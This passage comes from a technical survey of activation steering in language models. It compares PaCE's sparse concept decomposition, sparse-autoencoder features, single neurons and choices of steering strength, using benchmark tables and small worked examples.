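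| Unsteered | 15.0 | 43.4 | 0.041 | 16.6 | 54.9 |
| Prompt listing the undesirable concepts | 64.8 | 15.4 | – | 58.7 | 52.1 |
| Addition | 59.2 | 29.0 | 0.062 | 69.9 | 51.6 |
| Orthogonal projection | 58.9 | 34.1 | 0.514 | 62.1 | 52.9 |
| PaCE | 72.0 | 37.1 | 0.119 | 96.5 | 54.1 |

On the 13-billion-parameter model, PaCE scored highest in every category, usually by a wide margin, and lost less than a point on MMLU. On the smaller model, PaCE had the best average but the lowest score of the four methods on pornography (46.2, against 58.9 for addition), and the prompt was clearly better on political sensitivity.

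PaCE did less damage on MMLU than the other two steering methods, but the damage to the 7-billion-parameter model was still sizeable. The model's score fell from 43.4 to 37.1 per cent on questions that contained nothing harmful to remove. Since guessing scores 25 per cent, the model lost about a third of its lead over chance. Addition removed nearly four fifths of that lead. With the prompt, the score fell below chance, presumably because the model often failed to give a usable answer.

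In the timings, PaCE is about four times as fast as orthogonal projection, probably because of how the researchers implemented projection. Projecting out one vector takes a single dot product and a subtraction, scarcely more work than vector addition, so the gap can't be a general property of the two methods.

A more serious problem is that the comparison changes both the method and the number of concepts removed. Addition and projection removed only the concept "harmful", while PaCE removed 50 concepts. The researchers also ran an ablation on the smaller model, adding the parts of PaCE one at a time, which helps separate the two effects.

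| Version of PaCE | Safety | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionary of emotions, removing "disgust" | 50.2 | 7.26 |
| 10,000 concepts, removing "harmful" | 57.6 | 7.58 |
| Removing a cluster of 27 concepts such as "murder" and "cruelty" | 62.3 | 7.63 |
| Removing the 10 concepts that GPT-4 ranked worst | 65.1 | 7.70 |
| Removing the 50 concepts that GPT-4 ranked worst | 76.5 | 8.07 |

The last row shows the full method, whose category scores average 72.0, so the two tables are not perfectly comparable. But when "harmful" was the only target, decomposing over 10,000 concepts made the model no safer than addition or projection (57.6, against about 59 for both). It may have disrupted the model less, since fluency was 7.58, against 6.58 for addition and 7.46 for projection. The large gain in safety came from removing more concepts and choosing them better.

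One likely reason is that the dictionary contains many near-synonyms. If "harmful", "dangerous" and "damaging" have similar vectors, the elastic net divides the weight among them, so deleting one removes only its share. Luo and colleagues found that concept vectors with similar meanings cluster together, such as those for "college", "university" and "institute".

The argument for decomposition is that it allows many concepts to be removed at once. Luo and colleagues argue that subtracting or projecting out 50 vectors without decomposing the state would move it too far from the original and damage the model's language. This is plausible, especially for subtraction, which applies every vector at full strength whether or not its concept is present. But they did not report scores for this baseline, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of PaCE's advantage depends on the decomposition.

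PaCE's lead was much smaller against another kind of attack, in which an optimised string of text follows the harmful request. All the steering methods scored above 92 against this attack, and on the smaller model PaCE reached 96.7, compared with 94.5 for addition. Luo and colleagues suggest that role-play jailbreaks mix more concepts together, which leaves more for a decomposition to separate.

They also tested whether PaCE reduces made-up facts in biographies, again removing 50 concepts while the other steering methods removed only "fabrication". PaCE raised the larger model's factual accuracy score from 44.1 to 64.8 on one set of people, compared with 61.6 for a prompt and 59.3 for orthogonal projection. On the smaller model, the prompt scored slightly higher than PaCE, at 28.6 against 27.7.

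### Greedy solvers, and whether sparsity matters

The elastic net considers all the dictionary vectors together. A faster alternative is to pick them one at a time. Matching pursuit, which *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies to the hidden states of language models, repeats three steps:

1. Find the dictionary vector with the largest dot product, ignoring sign, with what remains of the state.
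2. Add that dot product to the vector's coefficient.
3. Subtract the corresponding multiple of the vector from what remains.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) chooses vectors in the same way but refits all the coefficients by least squares after each choice. As *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) notes, the remainder is then perpendicular to every vector chosen so far.

Refitting matters when vectors overlap. In the red-apple state, red and apple both have a dot product of 1.6 with (1.6, 0.8). Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of red. Plain matching pursuit gives red a coefficient of 1.6, is left with (0, 0.8), and gives apple a coefficient of 0.64. If it stops there, removing red subtracts 1.6, the same mistake as orthogonal projection. OMP selects the same two vectors but then refits, and finds the correct coefficients of 1 and 1.

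Luo and colleagues compared OMP with the elastic net on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Solver | Seconds per decomposition | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| OMP, 50 vectors | 0.045 | 63.1 |
| OMP, 100 vectors | 0.182 | 64.4 |
| OMP, 150 vectors | 0.381 | 66.9 |
| OMP, 200 vectors | 0.749 | 70.8 |
| Elastic net | 0.411 | 72.0 |

They interpret this as a loss of safety in exchange for speed, which an operator who needs a fast method might well accept. But the table also shows safety rising steadily as the code becomes less sparse. A test of different values of τ is stronger evidence against the idea that parsimony makes PaCE work. Setting τ to zero removes the pressure towards sparsity, so practically every vector in the dictionary gets some weight. This scored 68.9, only 3.1 points below the best setting, while penalising only absolute values, which pushes hardest for a sparse code, scored 66.5.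 The scores go up and down as τ increases (τ = 0.35 gave 65.4), so differences of a few points may be noise.

These experiments support decomposing the state over a large dictionary. They give much less reason to think that the decomposition has to be sparse.

### Successors up to 2026

*Concept Lancet* (2025) applies the method to image editing, replacing one concept with another. It decomposes the internal representation of the source image with the elastic net, exchanges one vector in the dictionary, and rebuilds the representation with the same coefficients and residual. To turn a normal bicycle into a rusty one, the user replaces the vector for "normal" with the vector for "rusty". The old coefficient sets the strength of the new concept, so the user doesn't have to choose it. In the two-dimensional example, replacing the "red" direction with a "green" one would give 1 × green + 1 ×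 apple.

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of PaCE, but it is not independent because both papers have the same first author, Jinqi Luo, and last author, René Vidal. It targets models that accept images as well as text, and its new dictionary has 15,661 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Each concept's vector is the difference between the mean for captioned photographs that fit the concept and the mean for those that do not. The researchers ran PaCE's procedure on this dictionary as a baseline for a new method that uses a sparse autoencoder to learn a better dictionary from it.

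The comparison with addition is fairer than in 2024, because the addition method now subtracts the ten most undesirable concepts and adds the ten most desirable. Each safety score below is an average over two jailbreak benchmarks and two judge models, on a scale from 0 to 100. MMMU is a multiple-choice exam with questions about images.

| Model | Measure | Unsteered | Addition | PaCE's procedure | Learned dictionary |
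|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safety | 55 | 69 | 80 | 93 |
| | MMMU (%) | 54.6 | 44.1 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA1.6-Mistral-7B | Safety | 47 | 82 | 85 | 91 |
| | MMMU (%) | 34.6 | 29.2 | 32.6 | 33.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Safety | 64 | 86 | 95 | 98 |
| | MMMU (%) | 66.3 | 53.2 | 59.5 | 62.0 |

PaCE's procedure again made the models safer than addition did, though only slightly on LLaVA, where addition did better on two of the four safety scores. Its advantage in general ability was more consistent. MMMU scores fell about half as much as under addition on Qwen and InternVL, and less than half as much on LLaVA. PaCE's procedure was also less likely to make a model refuse harmless requests that look risky. The refusal rate was 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent under addition and 9 per cent without steering.

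The learned dictionary did even better on safety and on MMMU, but the method that uses it also strengthens desirable concepts, so the change of dictionary alone does not explain the results in the last column.

The older procedure was slower, adding 49 per cent to the time per token on the Qwen model, mostly because of the elastic net, compared with 15 per cent for the learned dictionary and 11 per cent for addition. It could also make the text worse. In one example from Luo, Yang and colleagues, the model under PaCE's procedure answered a jailbreak safely but began by needlessly repeating a phrase about content policy.

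### When the dictionary contains "red apple"

In 2024, Luo and colleagues argued that a large dictionary also handles ambiguous words. The vector for "kill" may mix harmful and harmless senses, but the dictionary also contains "murder" and "spend". In a sentence about killing time, they expect the sparse code to favour "spend" and "time", so that removing violent concepts does no harm. They gave no measurements to support this, and the code's tendency to favour some concepts over others can also work against the method.

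Add a third vector to the earlier example, "red apple", which points along (1.6, 0.8). Rescaled to length 1, it is (0.894, 0.447). The state now has two simple descriptions:

- 1 × red + 1 × apple
- 1.789 × red apple

The description by "red apple" alone uses one vector instead of two (red and apple), and its coefficient of 1.789 is smaller than the sum of theirs, which is 2. With PaCE's settings for α and τ, the elastic net gives "red apple" a coefficient of 1.737 and sets the coefficients of red and apple to exactly zero.

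The task is still to remove red. If GPT-4 has labelled "red apple" benign, the state stays at (1.6, 0.8), with all of its red, because the coefficient of red is already zero. If GPT-4 has labelled "red apple" undesirable, PaCE subtracts almost the entire state, leaving (0.046, 0.023), which removes the apple along with the red. Neither label gives the correct result, (0.6, 0.8), which the same method nearly reached with the smaller dictionary.

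A less sparse code only partly solves the problem. With τ = 0.65, the coefficients are about 0.52 for red, 0.52 for apple and 0.80 for "red apple". Deleting red then removes roughly half the redness and leaves the rest in "red apple".

A dictionary made from frequent words will inevitably include some that combine more than one concept. "Murder" combines killing with wrongdoing, and "tyranny" combines government with cruelty. GPT-4 has to give each word a single label, even though part of its meaning may be unwanted and part essential to the user's question. It is unknown how often this harms real edits, because the safety and exam scores don't measure it.

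Researchers have studied the same problem directly in learned dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a sparse autoencoder can use fewer active features by learning "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle" when the two often occur together. *A is for Absorption* (2024) explains a related failure, in which the feature for a word such as "short" absorbs the direction for "starts with S", and the general feature then does not activate on that word. The description is still perfect and uses one feature instead of two. Switching off the "starts with S" feature would therefore miss every word whose own feature has absorbed that direction.

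In a small network with four artificial concepts, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another. A better solver would not prevent this, because the sparsity penalty itself favours combining the two concepts in one latent.

One remedy is to make the dictionary vectors more elementary. *MetaSAEs* (2026) adds a training penalty on features that other features can describe, and the resulting features were less likely to fire together and easier to interpret. A hand-made dictionary could be checked in a similar way by decomposing each vector over the rest. In the example, "red apple" is 0.559 × red + 0.559 × apple. Replacing it with those parts before the edit restores the coefficients of 1 and 1, and removing red then works again. PaCE has no such step, and it would be hard to decide which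 composites to break up in a dictionary of 10,000 words.

Even a correct decomposition is not enough to predict how the model will behave after the edit. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that concepts can add up in the hidden state without their effects adding up in the output, because later layers can make them reinforce or suppress one another. PaCE removes 50 concepts together, so testing each separately would not show their combined effect.

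*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) addresses both difficulties by relying less on the sparse code. Theorems guarantee that OMP finds the right vectors only if the dictionary vectors overlap little, but vectors from transformers are typically redundant and highly correlated. The method therefore uses a variant of OMP only to propose a small set of interventions. It then applies them to the running model and measures whether the target changed as intended, whether other outputs stayed the same, and how large the intervention had to be.

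## Steering with a few learned features or neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of features from the model's hidden states, without labels, so it can include concepts that nobody thought to list in a dictionary made from English words. To steer with it, a researcher looks for one feature, or a small set of features, that matches the concept and changes only those.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

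An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of activations, one per feature:

a = σ(W h + b)

Each row of the matrix W belongs to one feature, b is a list of offsets, and σ replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum:

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + b′

Here dᵢ is the vector that feature i contributes, and b′ is a fixed offset. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, write the quantity that training minimises as

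‖h − ĥ‖² + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero, much as the elastic net does in PaCE. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the largest activations. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) trained one of these on 77 million hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B. It represents each state of 4,096 numbers with 65,536 features, 256 of which are active at a time.

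PaCE finds its coefficients by solving an optimisation problem, whereas an SAE computes them with one matrix multiplication. In the red-apple model, the encoder's row for red could be (1, −0.75) and its row for apple (0, 1.25), with no offsets. The state (1.6, 0.8) gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 for red and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 for apple, which are the correct coefficients. A plain apple, (0.6, 0.8), gives 0 for red and 1 for apple. The row for red differs from the red vector because it has to cancel the overlap with apple. With more features than dimensions, no set of rows can cancel every overlap, so a real SAE needs thresholds to suppress the small false readings that remain.

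### Clamping a feature or adding its vector

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when the best SAE reconstructions of the time replace the hidden states at one layer, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

The usual remedy is to add the error back. To clamp feature i to a value c, the researcher sets aᵢ to c, runs the decoder, and adds h − ĥ to the result. Every other term cancels, which leaves

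new h = h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

This is the clamping operation from the start of the report, except that the encoder's activation aᵢ replaces the dot product. The plain apple has a component of 0.6 along red, but its activation for red is 0, so clamping that activation to zero leaves the apple unchanged. However, like the residual in PaCE, the error can contain part of the unwanted concept, and adding the error back leaves that part in place.

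A simpler method discards the encoder and adds a multiple of the feature's vector to every state, giving h + αdᵢ, as Tan, He and colleagues (2026) do in *SAEScientist-Bench*. The SAE is then used only as a source of ready-made steering vectors.

The best-known example of clamping is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model of the time, and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They clamped it to ten times its highest normal activation and kept the error term. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Anthropic then put the altered model online for a day, and it mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. The post *i am the golden gate bridge* reports that these features respond to a concept across languages and in both text and images,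 and that the bridge feature lies close to others for San Francisco and California. The intervention was parsimonious in that it changed only one concept, but it pushed the feature far beyond its normal range.

### Features that detect and features that drive

A feature that responds to hair in the input does not necessarily make the model write about hair, so looking at the texts on which each feature is most active may not find one that works for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, defined a separate score for each of these two roles, responding to a concept and making the model write about it.

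Both scores start from 20 tokens. To choose them, Arad and colleagues apply the unembedding to the feature's vector, as if it were the model's final hidden state, and take the tokens with the highest logits.

The input score is based on 20 to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active. It is the share of these sentences in which the token with the highest activation is also on the list.

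For the output score, they activate the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, then

P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

and the output score is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma 2, the Google model family in these tests, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracket is almost exactly 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. The listed tokens are also improbable after a neutral opening. In practice the output score is therefore close to the probability of the best listed token under steering. It takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

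One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". Steering with a feature in layer 22, which has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. When the steering was too strong, the model only repeated the word "hair".

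Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical of the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those tended to make the model write words that often appear with the feature's own word. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

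They then steered 50 openings with each feature and counted listed tokens in the continuations. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per continuation across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with an output score of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens the output score uses.

A better test uses concepts from *AXBENCH*, the benchmark on which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that SAE features steer poorly, a result still in dispute. On the benchmark's combined score for concept, fluency and instruction-following, features with an output score of at least 0.1 averaged 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with the figures Wu and colleagues published. In Arad and colleagues' own run, unfiltered features scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering improved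 the score 1.9-fold at layer 20 and only 1.2-fold at layer 31.

Even that comparison overstates how much the filter helps. Each concept in the benchmark comes with one feature, so removing a weak feature also removes its concept from the average. An operator who needs that concept still has to find another feature for it.

Looking at the tokens a feature promotes isn't enough to find one that steers well either. In a May 2026 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. Only one feature in each group steered the model on the chosen prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three features all looked related to blue until the researchers examined them more closely.

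### Choosing a set of features

A concept may be spread over several features. The usual way to select a set starts from the same contrasting texts as a difference of means, and compares the average activation of each feature:

Δaᵢ = average of aᵢ over texts with the concept − average of aᵢ over texts without it

The researcher keeps the features with the largest positive and negative differences, and the steering vector is the sum of Δaᵢdᵢ over that set. If the set included every feature, this sum would equal the ordinary difference of means, apart from reconstruction error. Selecting features therefore cleans up the difference of means by dropping the features with smaller differences.

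The choice of features depends on how the difference in activation is measured. SDCV divides the difference between a feature's average activations with and without the concept by the sum of the two variances, which favours consistent features over strong ones. Suppose feature A averages 4 with the concept and 1 without it, with variances of 2 and 1, while feature B averages 1 and 0.2, with both variances equal to 0.1. The plain difference is larger for A (3 against 0.8), but the SDCV score is larger for B (4 against 1). Other methods compare how often a feature is active, or how informative its activation is about the model's behaviour.

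In August 2026 Liu and colleagues argued that all such rankings miss useful features. SAEs often split one concept into several similar features, and some of these rank low even though they steer well. In their experiments, success stopped rising steadily as the set grew from 100 features to 1,500. They also built 32 sets by keeping the top 50 features and replacing the next 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these sets did better than the top 100, although the best of 32 random sets would often do so by chance.

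Liu and colleagues' method goes down the ranking and adds, with each feature, those with the most similar vectors from a larger pool. It multiplies the weight of each of these neighbours by its similarity to the closest feature already taken from the ranking. They added this step to four ranking methods and tested them on two models and three tasks (knowledge conflicts, sentiment and toxicity reduction). Success rose in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 1.4 percentage points and a maximum of 4.5.

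The ranking rule mattered far more. On the sentiment task with Llama 2, the four original rules had success rates of 45 to 66 per cent, and an ordinary difference of means reached 45 per cent. On the knowledge task with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the difference of means scored 60.3 per cent and beat all four SAE methods, even when they included the neighbours.

### One feature at a time, under a budget

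Ranking features separately ignores how they work together. Morise's method, from November 2026, chooses each new feature by what it would add to those already chosen.

It describes a set of texts by how often each feature is active on them. If a feature is active with probability p on the target texts and q on the starting texts, their divergence is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it measures how much the feature's being active or not reveals about which set a text came from. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.53 bits, and with 0.5 and 0.4 it is less than 0.01. The aim of steering is to make the starting texts resemble the target, so the method minimises the sum of j over all features.

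A steering vector built with feature weights z changes these probabilities. Morise estimates the change by passing the vector back through the encoder, and approximates the effect on the total divergence as

J(z) = t·z + ½ z·Qz

The list t contains the initial effect of each feature, and the matrix Q describes how quickly that effect diminishes and how much the features overlap. Both depend only on the SAE's weights and the measured probabilities, so the method doesn't need to generate any text. Each greedy step then works as follows:

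1. For the set S chosen so far, compute the best weights, z_S = −Q_SS⁻¹ t_S.
2. For every other feature k, compute what remains to be gained, e = t_k + Q_kS z_S, and how quickly the gain diminishes, q = Q_kk − Q_kS Q_SS⁻¹ Q_Sk.
3. The best weight for feature k is −e/q, which lowers the divergence by e²/2q.
4. Among the features that stay within the budget, add the one that lowers the divergence most.

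Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, with t = (−4, −3, −2). Each has a diagonal entry of 2 in Q, A and B have an overlap of 1.5, and C overlaps with neither. Alone, they would lower the divergence by 4, 2.25 and 1, so the method takes A with a weight of 2. For B, e is now −3 + 1.5 × 2 = 0, so adding B would not lower the divergence any further. The method adds C next, even though B alone would lower the divergence more than C alone.

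The budget uses a second formula of the same form to limit how far each new feature may push the model away from ordinary text. It also excludes unstable choices, since a very small q would produce an enormous weight. But the budget applies to each addition separately, so the finished vector can still push the model far from ordinary text. The researcher also has to set the overall strength by hand.

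Morise tested the method by asking models for one question about a debate topic, such as compulsory voting. The prompt did not say what type of question to ask, and steering had to produce one of seven types. Morise built the vectors from example questions written by DeepSeek 3.2. For the budget, the pooled example questions replaced ordinary text. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, classified 200 steered questions by type.

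The table shows the share assigned to the intended type on Gemma-2-9B, with steering at layer 31. Each figure is the best result from several settings that kept the format score at or above 4.9 out of 5. The last column shows the results of prompting for the type directly.

| Type of question | Morise's method | SDCV | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.975 |
| Causes | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
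| Scope | 0.925 | 0.595 | 0.255 |
| Consequences | 0.960 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
| Implementation | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Evidence | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.910 |
| Alternatives | 0.940 | 0.955 | 0.910 |

The new method averages 0.95 and SDCV 0.88, but most of the gap comes from questions about scope. At layer 20 the averages are nearly equal, at 0.87 and 0.86. The new method could also use either of two budgets, which gave it more chances at a high score. On Llama-3.1-8B it did much better than SDCV for evidence (0.85 against 0.49) and alternatives, but worse for scope. For causes it reached only 0.44, against 0.86 for a prompt.

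The same Qwen model had filtered the example questions, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that model about what each type means.

In a separate safety experiment, Morise examined the ten most influential features that a simpler version of the method selected. Four were active on dangerous content or on phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six responded to conversational phrases such as "It's important", and a researcher searching for features about harm would probably have missed them.

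### Decomposing an existing steering vector

An SAE can give a badly wrong answer about what a steering vector contains if a researcher feeds the vector to the encoder and looks at which features become active. There are two reasons for this.

A steering vector often removes concepts as well as adding them, but an encoder cannot output negative activations. In the red-apple model, the vector "apple minus red" is (−0.4, 0.8). The encoder computes −1 for red and 1 for apple, but σ changes the −1 to 0, so the vector seems only to add an apple.

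The other is that the encoder's offsets suit hidden states, and a steering vector isn't one. Suppose every state in the toy model also contains a constant part (0, 5). The encoder subtracts this part before it computes the activations, which is correct for any real state. But in a difference of means, the constant part has already cancelled. If the vector is a pure apple, (0.6, 0.8), the encoder still subtracts (0, 5), leaving (0.6, −4.2). It then gives 3.75 for red and 0 for apple, so it identifies the wrong concept. Rescaling the vector would not fix this, because the offsets do not scale with it.

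The solution is to encode the original hidden states first and subtract afterwards, as in the formula for Δaᵢ. Each state then keeps its constant part, and the differences can be negative. The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* compares this with sparse solvers applied to a refusal vector, and all the methods gave the same two features. The two approaches can agree when a few features dominate, but a vector with important negative parts would be a harder test.

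### Feature search by AI agents

An SAE can have more than 100,000 features, too many for a person to examine. In September 2026 Tan and colleagues tested whether AI agents could search them. Each of ten agents received 20 concepts, such as Portuguese or pharmaceutical dosing, and had to choose the best feature for each from 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B. The agents wrote test texts and submitted them to a tool that returned either the most active features or the activations of features they had selected for comparison.

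A reference feature for each concept came from public steering presets or from expert selection. On a score for separating texts about the concept from other texts, the best agent reached 92.9 out of 100, compared with 98.9 for the reference features. For steering, a judge model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the output on a scale from 0 to 4. The steering score is

100 × (rating with the feature − higher of the two control ratings) / 4

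with a minimum of zero. The controls were the unsteered model and a random direction of the same length. The best agent scored 31.5 and the reference features 57.8.

Tan and colleagues treat this gap as a weakness of the agents, but the agents could not test steering while they searched. They could only measure activations, which Arad and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to steering. Some of the reference features, by contrast, came from presets meant for steering. Both layers in the test, 9 and 20 of 42, are also in the first half of the model, where few features drive the output.

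On the Portuguese task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a feature so weakly active that it scored 4 on prominence, against 100 for the reference feature. Yet the chosen feature steered slightly better (89 against 85).

The agents also made mistakes with the evidence they had. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 submitted a feature that was more active on its English control text than on the Portuguese one and had no steering effect. It did well on cats, rejecting a promising feature after finding that "copycat killer" activated it more strongly than sentences about cats did. For clinical symptoms, GLM-5.2 chose a feature that was also highly active on a medical history without any symptoms. When researchers steered with that feature, the steered model answered a request for a short self-introduction with a rambling patient history.

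### Single neurons as steering vectors

The neurons in an MLP can serve as a dictionary of steering vectors. Each neuron computes an activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. A researcher can add that vector at any strength, as with an SAE feature, without any further training.

As part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap tested neuron steering on open-weight models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026). Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what each output vector contributes to the model's output. The chosen neurons steered about as well as trained methods. As detectors of harmful text, they did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers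 trained on labelled examples.

The standard objection to using single neurons is that each one responds to several unrelated things. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

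One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the name when its activation is negative, so adding its output vector with a positive strength should push the model away from "John". Steering with a neuron therefore requires checking the sign of its activation as well as its meaning.

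The *Neuron Persona Library*, a much larger but cruder experiment, pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B once up and once down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9 per cent), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus. The added vector was 0.5 to 1.25 times as long as a typical hidden state, so some of these replies may result from the size of the push rather than from what the neuron represents.

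### Whether steering still needs autoencoders

Researchers disagree about how far neurons can replace learned features. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that they mostly can, and that researchers can study a network directly without training a second model to untangle it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), by Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in the expert layers of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

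The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Morise's SAE describes a state with 256 features. The comparison is rough because the SAE figure covers one layer and leaves out the reconstruction error, but a complete description using neurons is clearly long.

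Steering towards a concept requires only one good vector, not a complete description. If a neuron supplies that vector as well as a trained method does, there is little reason to train an SAE just for steering. An operator with a few labelled examples can also compute a vector as a difference of means. An SAE that someone else has already trained is still a convenient source of candidate vectors, provided the operator tests their effect on the output.

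The case for SAEs is stronger when the aim is to remove a concept. The encoder estimates how much of the concept a state contains, whichever parts of the model put it there, and clamping then removes about that much. Switching off one neuron removes only that neuron's contribution. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests that removing a concept through neurons would often require finding many of them.

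## Steering strength and the measurement of success

Even with a good vector or feature, researchers must choose how much of it to add and how to judge whether the steering worked. Differences in these choices often explain disagreements about which method steers best.

### Strength relative to the hidden state

A steering strength of 5 can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another, because hidden states differ in length between models, layers and tokens. Most current language models rescale a hidden state to a standard length before each layer processes it, so the effect of a vector depends on how long it is compared with the state. The relative strength is

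r = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

where the double bars stand for length. Adding 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the state (2, 1), for instance, has a relative strength of 1.5 / 2.24, or 0.67. If v is perpendicular to h, as two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions roughly are, the addition turns the state by an angle whose tangent is r. A relative strength of 0.05 turns it by about 3 degrees, 0.5 by 27 degrees, and 1 by 45 degrees.

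Some papers use other scales. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, set the strength as a multiple of the length of each token's activation vector, which gives every token the same relative strength. Wu and colleagues multiply a "steering factor" by the concept's highest activation on a set of texts, so the same factor can give different concepts different relative strengths.

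### The usable range

Too little steering has no noticeable effect, and too much ruins the text. Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, mapped the range in between for an art installation. In it, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's sea novella *Typhoon*, and steering controls how stormy the prose is. The project's literary artist rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). The steering vector at each layer is the mean hidden state on 74 calm passages minus the mean on 117 stormy ones, so adding it makes the prose calmer and subtracting it makes the prose stormier.

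The researchers tried eight relative strengths, from 0.05 to 0.5, at each of the model's 28 layers, for 224 settings in total. For each setting they generated 20 continuations by steering five calm and five stormy openings in both directions. A linear probe trained on the artist's ratings measured how stormy each continuation was, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its coherence from 1 to 5. Conrad's own paragraphs averaged 4.91 for coherence.

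Steering had the most control in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but coherence also fell there. At the most extreme settings, the judge refused to rate some of the output. Wei and colleagues therefore discarded every setting with an average coherence of 2.5 or less, then chose eight of the rest to cover the scale from calm to storm, rather than choosing the settings with the most control. Those eight had an average coherence of 3.5, so even the selected settings reduced quality considerably. Turning a calm passage stormy was also easier than turning a stormy one calm, so the strength needed depends on the text already in the model's context.

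In a second sweep over the same layers and strengths, the vectors were meant to steer the model away from faulty text, such as repeated words, scenes from some other story, or remarks by the model as an AI assistant. The openings included faulty passages from earlier runs. Without steering, a judge model classified 83 per cent of the continuations of these faulty passages as clean. With steering, the share fell to 78 per cent at the weakest strength and 10 per cent at the strongest. The probe for faulty text, which takes only hidden states as input, still scored strong steering in the middle layers as a success.

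The range of useful steering strengths has no fixed limits. Wu and colleagues found that a model's answers became steadily less relevant to the user's request as strength increased, whichever method they used. The amount of the concept in the answers rose and then fell when they steered at earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at later ones. A vector can also have different effects at different strengths, as Hewitt's four-task vector did, so slightly increasing a strength that works does not guarantee more of the same effect.

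The right strength can change within a single answer too. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, used an SAE feature to make Gemma-2-2B reason step by step about school mathematics. At a constant strength of 600 the model wrote only "Since Since Since", and at 200 it kept some accuracy but still did poorly. Xie's solution was to start strong and fade out:

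αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

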